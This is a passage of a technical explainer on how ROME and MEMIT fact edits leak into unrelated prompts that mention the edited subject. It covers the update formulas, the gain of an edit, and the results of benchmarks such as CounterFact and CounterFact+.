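# How rank-one fact edits leak into other prompts that mention the edited subject

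## What a rank-one fact edit changes in a language model

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in a trained language model by altering some of its weights, without retraining it. Two widely used methods are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which inserts one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT, which can insert thousands. Both usually make the model give the new answer, but both can also change its answers to unrelated prompts that mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT-2-medium, a model with 355 million parameters. The edited model then completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre.

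Mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such effects "loud facts". A more general term is leakage, meaning an edit's unwanted effect on prompts that contain the edited subject but do not ask for the edited fact. The Louvre example originated in a hackathon project. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong about ROME's limits, quotes an early version in which the edited model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". People picked these prompts by hand as illustrations, so they show that leakage happens but not how often.

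### Facts, layers and memories

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Louvre, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, the edit target o*. To elicit the fact, researchers give the model a prompt that expresses s and r, such as "The Louvre is located in", and read the probabilities of the next word. They often insert false facts, such as the Louvre being in Rome, because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

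Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector that passes through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) adds a transformation of the token's own vector. The running sum of these contributions is called the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

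An MLP consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix widens the vector, typically fourfold, and the second returns it to its original size. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued that the two matrices work like a memory, in which each row of the first is a key that responds to some pattern in the text and the matching row of the second is the value that the layer then adds to its output. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key.

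ROME uses a variant of this idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix, W, as a memory by itself. The key is the whole vector k that enters W, and the value is the output vector Wk. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses "key" for the activations between the two matrices. In ROME, changing a fact means changing what W returns for one particular k.

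Meng and colleagues chose k using what they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual prompts, added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model tended to lose the answer, and then restored internal states to their clean values to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from states just before the prediction, the strongest effects came from middle layers at the subject's last token. There, MLPs accounted for 6.6 percentage points of recovered probability, compared with 1.6 for attention.

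They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at the subject token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. *But is it really in Rome* explains that when the model processes "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in", it has not yet reached "is located in", so the MLPs have to write many facts about the tower into the residual stream at once. Attention can select the location only later. ROME makes its change at the subject token, before the model has processed the words that determine which fact is needed.

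### The ROME update

ROME replaces the matrix W in a single layer (layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, layer 5 of GPT-J) with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here k* is the subject key, the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. The value vector v* is what the edited matrix should return for that key, and Wk* is what the old matrix returns, so v* − Wk* is the change the edit must produce. C describes which keys are common in ordinary text and is, up to a constant, the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 keys. Meng and colleagues collected these keys by running Wikipedia articles through the model and sampling from all kinds of tokens, not just names. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that are common among ordinary keys, which minimizes the disturbance to existing memories in the least-squares sense. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k*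 equals v* exactly.

The method is called rank-one because a column vector times a row vector gives a matrix of rank one. The edit can therefore only add a multiple of v* − Wk* to the layer's output. The scaling factor, called the gain of the edit, depends on the vector that enters the matrix.

The vector at the subject's last token varies with the preceding text, so ROME computes its key, k*, by averaging that vector over random prefixes placed before the subject. Meng and colleagues sampled twenty prefixes, half of five tokens and half of ten. Without prefixes, the method's overall score on their tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1. In their definition of k*, each text ends with the subject, so the words of the relation do not affect the key. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) instead defines k* with the whole edit prompt after each prefix. The two definitions give the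 same key when the prompt opens with its subject, because later words cannot affect the vector. But in a prompt like "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the relation words before the subject would affect the key.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the released ROME code, which produced the original results, does not quite compute the formula above. In the term Wk*, and in one of the two places where k* appears in the denominator, the code uses the key from the bare prompt instead of the average over prefixes. With two different keys, the denominator can come close to zero and make the update enormous, which explained why single edits had sometimes wrecked a model. In 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J, a version that used the averaged key throughout was about as good as the original code at inserting the fact and somewhat better on rephrased prompts.

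### How ROME chooses the new value

The update formula needs a v*, and most of what the edit does to the model's answers depends on this choice. ROME finds it by trial. It overrides the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a candidate vector z, runs the model, and adjusts z by gradient descent for at most 20 steps. The weights stay as they are during this search. The quantity it minimises is

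L(z) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P_z[o* | xⱼ + p] + λ · KL(P_z[· | p′] ‖ P[· | p′])

where P_z stands for the model's probabilities with z in place and P for those of the untouched model. The first term falls as the edit target o* becomes more probable after the edit prompt p, averaged over random prefixes xⱼ. The second is a penalty. Its prompt p′ has the form "[subject] is a", and the KL divergence measures how far the model's next-word probabilities for that prompt have moved from where they were.

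Meng and colleagues added the penalty to guard against what they call essence drift, in which an edit to one property changes what kind of thing the subject is. After they used a fine-tuning method to place Liberty Island in Scotland, for example, the model described the island as a university campus. Essence drift also occurs with ROME, despite the penalty. When they changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as something Microsoft had used for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". The larger GPT-J still described it as a game. The researchers call essence drift a subtle form of "bleedover" that is easier to spot by reading the output than to measure.

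The guard's strength in practice is also unclear. The ROME paper gives its weight λ as 100, but *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, lists 0.0625 as the default in the released ROME code for GPT-J.

The penalty covers very little, whatever its weight. For the Louvre, the objective contains only a prompt about the museum's location and one that begins "Louvre is a". It includes no questions about the museum's architect, opening year or paintings, and no text that mentions the Louvre and then turns to somebody else in the next sentence. Suppose one candidate z makes "Rome" more likely only when the prompt asks where the Louvre is, and another makes "Rome" more likely after nearly anything that follows the word "Louvre". If both leave the continuation of "Louvre is a" unchanged, the objective does not favor the first. The matrix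 C does not help, because it limits the damage to other keys, and a different question about the Louvre can produce the same key at the edited layer.

### MEMIT and FT-L

MEMIT keeps the main parts of ROME, including the key at the subject's last token, but spreads the change over several consecutive MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first searches for a vector that would produce the edit target if it replaced the subject's residual stream at the top of this range. It then works upwards, with each layer supplying an equal share of the change still missing. Within a layer, MEMIT adds RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ to the matrix, where K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, R holds the changes they need, and C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a large weight.

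For a single fact, MEMIT's update reduces to ROME's formula with a 1 added to the denominator (if C₀ replaces C), so the layer's output changes by a little less than the full amount. ROME requires an exact match to the new memory, while MEMIT allows a compromise between old and new memories. As printed, MEMIT's search objective has only the term that raises the probability of the target, with no essence penalty, although in practice Meng and colleagues also cap the size of the change.

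Both methods need a baseline that does not assume the MLP works as a memory, and the usual one is constrained fine-tuning, or FT-L (the ROME paper writes FT+L). It derives from *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), which found that ordinary fine-tuning on altered facts left a model with almost no accuracy on the unaltered ones. Directly limiting the loss on all the unaltered facts would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues limited how far the weights could move. The version that Meng and colleagues compare with ROME uses gradient descent on one MLP matrix to raise the probability of the edit target, and after each step it clamps every weight in that matrix to within a small distance of its original value (0.0005 for GPT-2 XL). FT-L does not compute a subject key or single out the subject's last token.

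### Efficacy and paraphrase scores

Meng and colleagues defined two scores to measure whether an edit has worked on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts to insert. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the edit target has a higher probability than the true object on the edit prompt. The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to two rewordings of the prompt. An edit can therefore pass even if the model's first choice is some third word. The standard is stricter on zsRE, a question-answering dataset also used for editing, where the target must be the model's first choice.

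The ROME paper reports these CounterFact scores, in per cent:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, FT-L | 99.1 | 48.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-J, FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 |

FT-L nearly always gets the edit prompt right but fails on about half of the rewordings, while ROME succeeds on almost all of them. MEMIT has an advantage over ROME when editing many facts at once. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 98.9 and a paraphrase score of 88.6, while ROME, applied one edit after another, had dropped to about 50 on both.

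CounterFact's paraphrase prompts can put unrelated text before the edited subject. The dataset's first record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and one of its two paraphrase prompts opens with a sentence about an unreleased album for Capitol Nashville before continuing "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". It is reasonable to require the edit to take effect there. But the edit target is the desired answer in every efficacy and paraphrase prompt, so an edit that produced "English" after any mention of Darrieux would get perfect scores on both. Only CounterFact's third main score, the neighbourhood score, counts the target as a mistake, and its prompts are about other people.

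## Why the edit acts wherever the subject is mentioned

ROME's update formula contains a key for the subject but nothing for the relation. How strongly an edit acts on a prompt therefore depends on how closely the prompt's vectors match the subject key, regardless of which relation the prompt is about.

### The gain of an edit

Take any vector k that enters the edited matrix. Multiplying ROME's W′ by k gives

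W′k = Wk + g(k)(v* − Wk*), where g(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The gain g(k) is the multiple of v* − Wk* that the edit adds to the layer's old output, Wk. The gain is 1 when k equals k*. When k*ᵀC⁻¹k is zero, the gain is also zero and the output doesn't change. Because the gain is linear in k, it can also be negative or greater than 1.

The model applies W′ at every token, so each token in a prompt has its own gain. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, the mean square of the gain over ordinary tokens is 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). For a typical key, k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is about as large as the number of dimensions, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, so the gain is usually around 1 per cent. The edit therefore has little effect except at tokens whose keys resemble the subject key.

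Two other papers derive the same quantity for different purposes. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain why long series of edits ruin a model. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls it key-space propagation and uses it to study whether an edit made in English carries over to other languages. Both describe it geometrically, in a space where all keys have been multiplied by C^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, makes ordinary keys vary equally in every direction. In the whitened space, the gain measures how far k extends along k*, as a fraction of the length of k*.

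MEMIT works the same way within each layer. With many facts, each incoming key k has one gain per edit, given by the vector K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹k, and the layer adds up all the edits' changes, each weighted by its gain.

### A two-dimensional example

The numbers here are illustrative; real keys have thousands of dimensions. Let C = diag(4, 1), so ordinary keys vary more along the first coordinate than the second, and let k* = (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1), and the denominator of the gain is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.

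| Key entering the matrix | Calculation | Gain | Gain without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, k* = (2, 1) | (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same subject in another context, (1.6, 1.0) | (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Another subject, (2, −0.8) | (1.0 − 0.8) / 2 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

The other subject's key matches k* perfectly in the first coordinate, but many ordinary keys do too, so C⁻¹ gives that match little weight. Without C, this subject would receive 64% of the edit instead of 10%.

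The same weighting makes the gain sensitive to small differences in rare directions. Lowering the first coordinate of k* by 0.4 reduces the gain by 0.1, while lowering the second by 0.4 reduces it by 0.2. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The keys for one subject had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 across statements, questions and instructions. Yet the change MEMIT's update made to the layer's output differed between these forms by a vector of average length 26.1, compared with 17.4 when they replaced C with the identity matrix. So two keys with a cosine similarity close to 1 can still receive noticeably different amounts of the edit.

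### Words after the subject and words before it

Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, words after the subject cannot affect its key. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is painted" are identical up to "Tower", so the model computes exactly the same key there for both, and the edited matrix returns the same altered output. No choice of k*, C or v* could make the edit change the output at that token for one prompt but not the other.

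Relation words that come before the subject can affect its key. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 100 facts, each using a different relation. When all the facts were about "John Smith" and had the form "John Smith's [relation] is", the average distance between keys was 0.0. With "The name of the [relation] of John Smith is", it rose to 10.5. When every fact was about a different person, the average distance was about 26 with either wording. With the relation first, keys for the same person were about 40% as far apart as keys for different people.

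ROME computes k* by averaging the subject's key over several prefixes, which helps keep the gain near 1 when other text comes before the subject. Because the gain is linear in k, its average over the sampled prefixes is exactly 1. Averaging keeps what the subject's keys have in common and largely cancels what each prefix contributes. In a new context, the gain differs from 1 only as far as the context shifts the key along k* in the whitened space. When Meng and colleagues added ten 50-token prefixes to the usual twenty short ones, the overall score rose by only 0.1.

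Longer contexts can reduce the gain considerably. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to prompts for Llama-2-7B and found that a normalised similarity corresponding to the gain ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Rephrasing the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", had a larger effect, with values generally below 0.4. Translation can reduce the gain further. In Llama-3.1-8B, Verma and colleagues found that the gain of an English edit peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German prompts and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu prompts. The edit is tied much more to the subject's name as written in the edit prompt than to the person or place it refers to.

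A subject at the very start of the input can be an exception. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, a 2024 paper, examined edits that had made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse and found that the subject's key without a prefix differed greatly from the average over prefixes. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B survived the same edits because they automatically put a special token before the text. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too. The collapse comes from the mixed denominator that Gupta and colleagues found in the released ROME code. That denominator is also the numerator of the gain on the bare prompt, so where it is close to zero, a corrected edit would barely act there.

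### Which prompts receive the edit

The gain at "Louvre" is the same in "The Louvre was designed by" as in "The Louvre is located in", because the words that differ come after "Louvre" and cannot affect the model's computation there. The altered vector therefore enters the residual stream at "Louvre" in both prompts, and the rest of the model completes the prompt about the architect using a change that ROME optimised for location.

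The edit also acts when the prompt mentions the Louvre and then changes topic, as in "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from". The model processes "Louvre" before it reaches Obama's name, so the new topic cannot lower the gain at "Louvre". The gain at Obama's tokens may be close to zero, but later tokens can still attend to the altered vector at "Louvre". That vector cannot influence predictions the model makes before "Louvre" appears.

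An edit can also affect prompts that don't mention the edited subject, if they name another subject with a similar key. Hu and colleagues computed gains between 128 subjects from CounterFact in 11 models, including GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama models. Most were close to zero, particularly in larger models, but a few were very high. In the first layer of four of the models, the gain between the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. In GPT-J it was 1.00, the same as between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would also make the model give French as Bukovsky's.

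Hu and colleagues suggest that these pairs are closely related in meaning. Spelling could also explain the overlap, since both surnames end in "ovsky" and both version numbers in ".1". By the first layer, the model can have done little to combine a name's last token with the earlier ones. ROME edits later layers, where overlaps are more likely to reflect meaning. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan came from a passage about basketball assists that ended in "Kobe".

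Researchers disagree about whether C is needed to keep the keys of different subjects apart. Liu and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.04 between the raw keys of different subjects and argue that C is redundant. But Hu and colleagues found that in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees only after whitening. The measurements come from different models and possibly different layers, so both findings could be right.

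CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test for this overlap between subjects. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share the original fact with the edited subject because they expected such neighbours to be close to that subject in the model's internal space. This expectation is about subjects with similar keys, so it doesn't cover prompts that contain the edited subject itself.

### From an altered vector to a wrong answer

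A gain near 1 means that the layer's output has changed by nearly the full edit, but the model's answer may not change. ROME edits a layer in the first half of GPT-J or GPT-2 XL, so many layers follow the edit. In those layers, the final token might attend little to the subject or might extract information that the edit did not affect. Measuring the effect on the answer therefore requires examining the later layers, including attention drift, which is an increase in the final token's attention to the subject after the edit.

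Whether the edit changes the model's answer depends on the gain and on how far behind the edit target starts. Suppose that the true answer is 3 points ahead of the target in logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities, and that the full edit, with a gain of 1, puts the target 6 points ahead. Suppose also that the effect is proportional to the gain, although real models are not this linear. The target then overtakes the true answer once the gain exceeds one third. On a prompt about something else, the target may start much further behind, and even the full edit may not be enough. Yan and colleagues use a similar argument, with a single attention layer between the edit and the prediction.

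Even so, the evidence suggests that edits are often stronger than they need to be. ROME's search for v* can continue until the loss falls to 0.05, when the target's probability on the edit prompt is about 95% or more. Yan and colleagues found that the resulting vectors were much longer than the outputs they replaced. After the 512-token passages, when the gain could be as low as 0.2, ROME's edits to Llama-2-7B still succeeded 89.8% of the time, compared with 100% without the passages. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the value vectors for single facts and found that accuracy on the edited answers did not fall below 90% until the noise reached an average length of 92.9. This strength makes an edit reliable in new contexts, but it also means that the edit can change the answer to an unrelated prompt even when the gain there is moderate.

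Conversely, a high gain may not produce the desired answer. Verma and colleagues compared the change an English edit makes with the change the same fact would need in another language, and found that the two pointed in largely different directions. So even if a translated prompt received the full English edit, the model could still fail to give the new fact.

### Two edits to one subject

Because edits to the same person share a key, they should interfere with one another, while edits to different people should not. Editing both John Smith's employer and his birthplace, for example, requires two different value vectors for the same key, but a matrix can return only one output for a given input. Researchers can test this prediction without measuring leakage.

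For MEMIT, the size of the conflict follows from the formula. If n edits share a key k and need changes r₁ to rₙ, the layer's output for k changes by

(r₁ + … + rₙ) × q / (1 + nq), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

When q is large, this is close to the average of the changes. Each fact gets at most 1/n of the change it needs, mixed with equal amounts of the other facts' changes. With ROME, the second edit replaces the first edit's output. The search for the new vector starts from the edited model, but its objective has no term for keeping the first fact.

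Dong and colleagues tested this with facts from Wikidata, one for each of 100 relations that apply to people. In one dataset every fact was about "John Smith", and in the other each was about a different person. The relations and objects were the same in both. Every sentence had the form "subject's relation is object", so the relation always followed the name. The table gives the share of successful edits when the researchers inserted all 100 facts at once.

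| Model | MEMIT, 100 names | MEMIT, one name | FT-L, 100 names | FT-L, one name | MEMIT-Merge, one name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

MEMIT's success with a single name dropped sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten. FT-L, which does not compute a subject key, did about as well with one name as with 100, which suggests that MEMIT's drop was not simply due to the difficulty of giving one person many new attributes. Dong and colleagues also compared batches of facts whose keys were about 0, 10 and 25 apart on average, and MEMIT did better the further apart they were. The batches also differed in their sentence templates, so distance may not be the only cause,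 but the trend matches the shared-key account's prediction.

Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value vector that works for all of a subject's new facts together. It roughly doubles MEMIT's success with one name, as the last column of the table shows. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single altered output at "Smith" supported the right answers to about 70 different questions, so later layers must have been able to select the information relevant to each. A shared key therefore does not force the model to give the same answer to every question. A value vector can be selective about relations if the search requires it, but ROME's search, which uses one fact and one "[subject] is a" prompt, does not require this selectivity.

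However, Liu and colleagues found that merged value vectors withstood noise of average length only 23.3, about a quarter of the figure for single facts. They also tested whether edited models could use their new facts when following instructions. With several edits per subject, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 35.9% after MEMIT and 75.1% after MEMIT-Merge, compared with 22.4% before editing. AlphaEdit, a newer variant of MEMIT that restricts updates to directions that existing knowledge barely uses, reached only 34.3%. This restriction does not resolve a conflict between two edits with the same key.

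Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, studied the conflict with a larger and more varied set of facts. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, so they built a benchmark called S²RKE, with 22,064 edits about 4,503 subjects, including people, buildings and organisations. They tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

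Duan and colleagues then found that the first edit in a series scored much lower when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one, as one would expect if later edits overwrite earlier ones. When two MEMIT edits to GPT-J shared a subject, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded far less often.

In a preliminary experiment on GPT-J using CounterFact, the total number of MEMIT edits was held fixed while each subject received one, two or three edits. Efficacy and paraphrase scores fell as the number of edits per subject rose, but the neighbourhood score did not change.

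## The neighbourhood test and what it missed, 2022–2023

CounterFact's neighbourhood test checks whether an edit has changed the model's answers about other subjects. ROME's edits barely lowered the scores on this test, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the edits were specific. But the test prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they cannot reveal leakage into prompts that do. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put a sentence about the edited subject in front of each prompt, the scores fell steeply.

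### How CounterFact chooses its neighbours

Meng and colleagues first measured specificity on zsRE, where each record includes one unrelated fact picked at random. GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of these facts right before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% right after editing with any of seven methods. They concluded that the measure was insensitive, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects and a random sample contains few of them.

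CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts deliberately use subjects related to the edited one. The dataset's 21,919 records were built from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings for each relation. For each record, a Wikidata search found other subjects that have the same relation to the same true object. The record includes ten prompts sampled from those formed by putting these subjects into ParaRel's phrasings. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, for example, the neighbours might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which are also in Paris.

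In the record that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the ten prompts mention eight other native French speakers, including Montesquieu and the politicians Léon Blum and Raymond Barre. Some prompts use the same wording as the edit ("The mother tongue of Léon Blum is"), while others differ ("Maurice Genevoix, speaker of"). The right answer is always "French", and the test checks for the wrong answer "English".

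The choice of neighbours depends only on the relation and the true object, so another record that changes a French speaker's mother tongue can use the same prompts as Darrieux's. Each record has ten neighbourhood prompts, but the whole dataset contains only 82,650 different ones.

### Neighbourhood Score and Magnitude

Meng and colleagues computed two numbers from these prompts. Let P′ be the edited model's probability for the next word, o the true object and o* the edit target.

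- The Neighbourhood Score is the share of prompts for which P′(o) > P′(o*).
- The Neighbourhood Magnitude is the average of P′(o) − P′(o*).

Suppose the edited model gives "French" a probability of 9% and "English" 4% after "The native language of Montesquieu is". The prompt passes even if "French" is not the model's first choice, and it contributes 5 percentage points to the Magnitude.

The ROME paper reports these results, with the Score in per cent and the Magnitude in percentage points. FT fine-tunes one layer without FT-L's limit on the weights, and MEND trains a separate network to produce edits.

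| Model and method | Neighbourhood Score | Neighbourhood Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, FT | 40.4 | −6.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, FT-L | 70.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 37.9 | −11.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 75.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-J, FT | 10.3 | −50.7 |
| GPT-J, FT-L | 78.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 53.9 | −6.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 78.9 | 5.2 |

The unedited models fail on about a fifth of the neighbourhood prompts, so an edited model's score should be compared with the unedited model's score, not with 100%. ROME lowers the score by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. FT-L does about as well as ROME on these prompts in GPT-J, but it often fails on paraphrases. Meng and colleagues combined efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores into a harmonic mean. ROME reached 89.2 in GPT-2 XL and 91.5 in GPT-J, while the next best method, FT-L,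 reached 66.9 and 68.7.

They concluded that only ROME achieved both generalisation and specificity, and that every other method they tested either failed to generalise or changed the answers for unrelated subjects. They had argued that inserting a fact with both properties would demonstrate a fine-grained understanding of how the model stores facts, so the result mattered for their theory as well as for the method. They also used the Neighbourhood Score to compare edits at different layers and tokens. Edits at the subject's last token in the middle layers did best, which agreed with their causal tracing.

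One of Meng and colleagues' sample edits changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After this edit, GPT-2 XL also placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine when edited with MEND, but not with ROME. However, the ROME-edited model wrote that Curie often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, whereas the unedited model had named his wife, Marie. They presented this as good generalisation because the text describes Curie as a physician. It could also count as leakage, since the edit was supposed to change Curie's field, not his collaborators, and the neighbourhood test has no prompt that would settle which it is.

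### What the test leaves out

None of the ten prompts in the Darrieux record contains her name, so the gain is usually close to zero on all of them. A good Neighbourhood Score therefore shows that the subject key differs from the neighbours' keys, but very little about the value vector. An edit that made the model output "English" after any mention of Darrieux would score nearly the same as one with the same key that changed only the answer about her mother tongue.

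One prompt in the record, "Danielle Darrieux was born in", names Darrieux but concerns a different fact. Meng and colleagues used it and other openings to generate longer texts, then measured how closely the vocabulary of these texts matched that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property, in this case native speakers of English. The match is likely to improve if the edit also moves her birthplace to England. ROME raised this consistency score from 31.9 to 41.9 in GPT-2 XL, more than any other method. Some of that increase may reflect a reasonable inference, since a native speaker of English is more likely to come from an English-speaking country. But plain leakage also raises the score, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

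Because the test compares only two words, it can also miss a large rise in a third. If an edit lowers "French" from 9% to 5% for Montesquieu, leaves "English" at 4% and raises "German" to 60%, the prompt still passes because "French" remains more likely than "English". The Score and the Magnitude would also miss the rise of "Vatican" in the Louvre example.

The neighbourhood test can miss a lot of change even in prompts that do not mention an edited subject. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch. The share of neighbourhood prompts on which the model preferred the true object to the edit target fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%. Yet on 23.2% of the prompts, the edited model's most likely next token differed from the unedited model's.

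They then varied the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving existing memories by a factor of 10,000. The two-word score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while agreement with the unedited model on the most likely token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. The two measures can also rank methods differently. An editor called WISE had a two-word score of 83.4%, worse than MEMIT's, but its most likely token matched the unedited model's on 97.7% of prompts. Only 18% of WISE's edits succeeded, so it had changed little.

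The model's top token can change without its answer changing, because the model may begin the same answer with another word. Liu, Xu and colleagues also looked only at the first token after each prompt. Still, their results show that a nearly constant Neighbourhood Score is weak evidence that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

### The first reports of leakage

The first signs of leakage came from people testing edits by hand. The LessWrong post on ROME's limits describes tests from the summer of 2022, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the author noticed that the model seemed to bring up Rome readily whenever a prompt mentioned the tower. The author then compared how often the model named the new city after the edit with how often it had named the old city before. Rome appeared much more often than Paris had, but the pattern was less clear for other places.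 In another test, an edit about Jeff Bezos made the model answer "French" whenever his name was in the prompt. The author used this mainly to show that the edit depended on the name and did not reliably carry over to descriptions such as "founder of Amazon".

The clearest demonstration came from an interpretability hackathon that the research group Apart Research held in November 2022. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* includes the abstract of a project on the hazards of ROME by Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates. They asked whether an edit is consistent with simple logic and whether it has side effects. On logic, they found that changing Michelle Obama's spouse to Trump did not change Trump's spouse to Michelle Obama, and that changing the Louvre's city to Rome did not change its country to Italy.

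The side effects were the "loud facts" seen in the Louvre example. The team proposed a harder test, Specificity+, and expected it to expose the problem in ROME and perhaps in other editors. Fine-tuning seemed to produce loud facts too, though less often. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the entries with Esben Kran, called the project a clever minimal example of a hole in the ROME paper's metrics, but thought those metrics were better than the ones in other papers.

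Kran and others joined Hoelscher-Obermaier in turning the project into the 2023 paper, which replaced the hand-picked examples with a systematic test.

### CounterFact+

CounterFact+, the benchmark from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, puts the edited statement in front of each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. A prompt from the Darrieux record becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still "French", because the first sentence has no bearing on Montesquieu. This is called a distractor test. They call the benchmark dynamic because the prompts change with the edit. Yao and colleagues introduced the similarly named CounterFactPlus in 2023, but it is a different dataset. Its multi-hop questions test whether a model can reason from an edited fact.

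The added sentence begins with the edit prompt, so the gain at "Darrieux" is the same as when the model is asked for the edited fact. The model then has to answer a question about someone else.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME and FT-L on GPT-2-medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEMIT on the two larger models. They made one edit at a time, including with MEMIT. The table gives the Neighbourhood Score, in per cent, on both versions of the test.

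| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium, unedited | 75 | 46 | 29 |
| GPT-2-medium, FT-L | 52 | 21 | 31 |
| GPT-2-medium, ROME | 72 | 11 | 61 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 | 26 |
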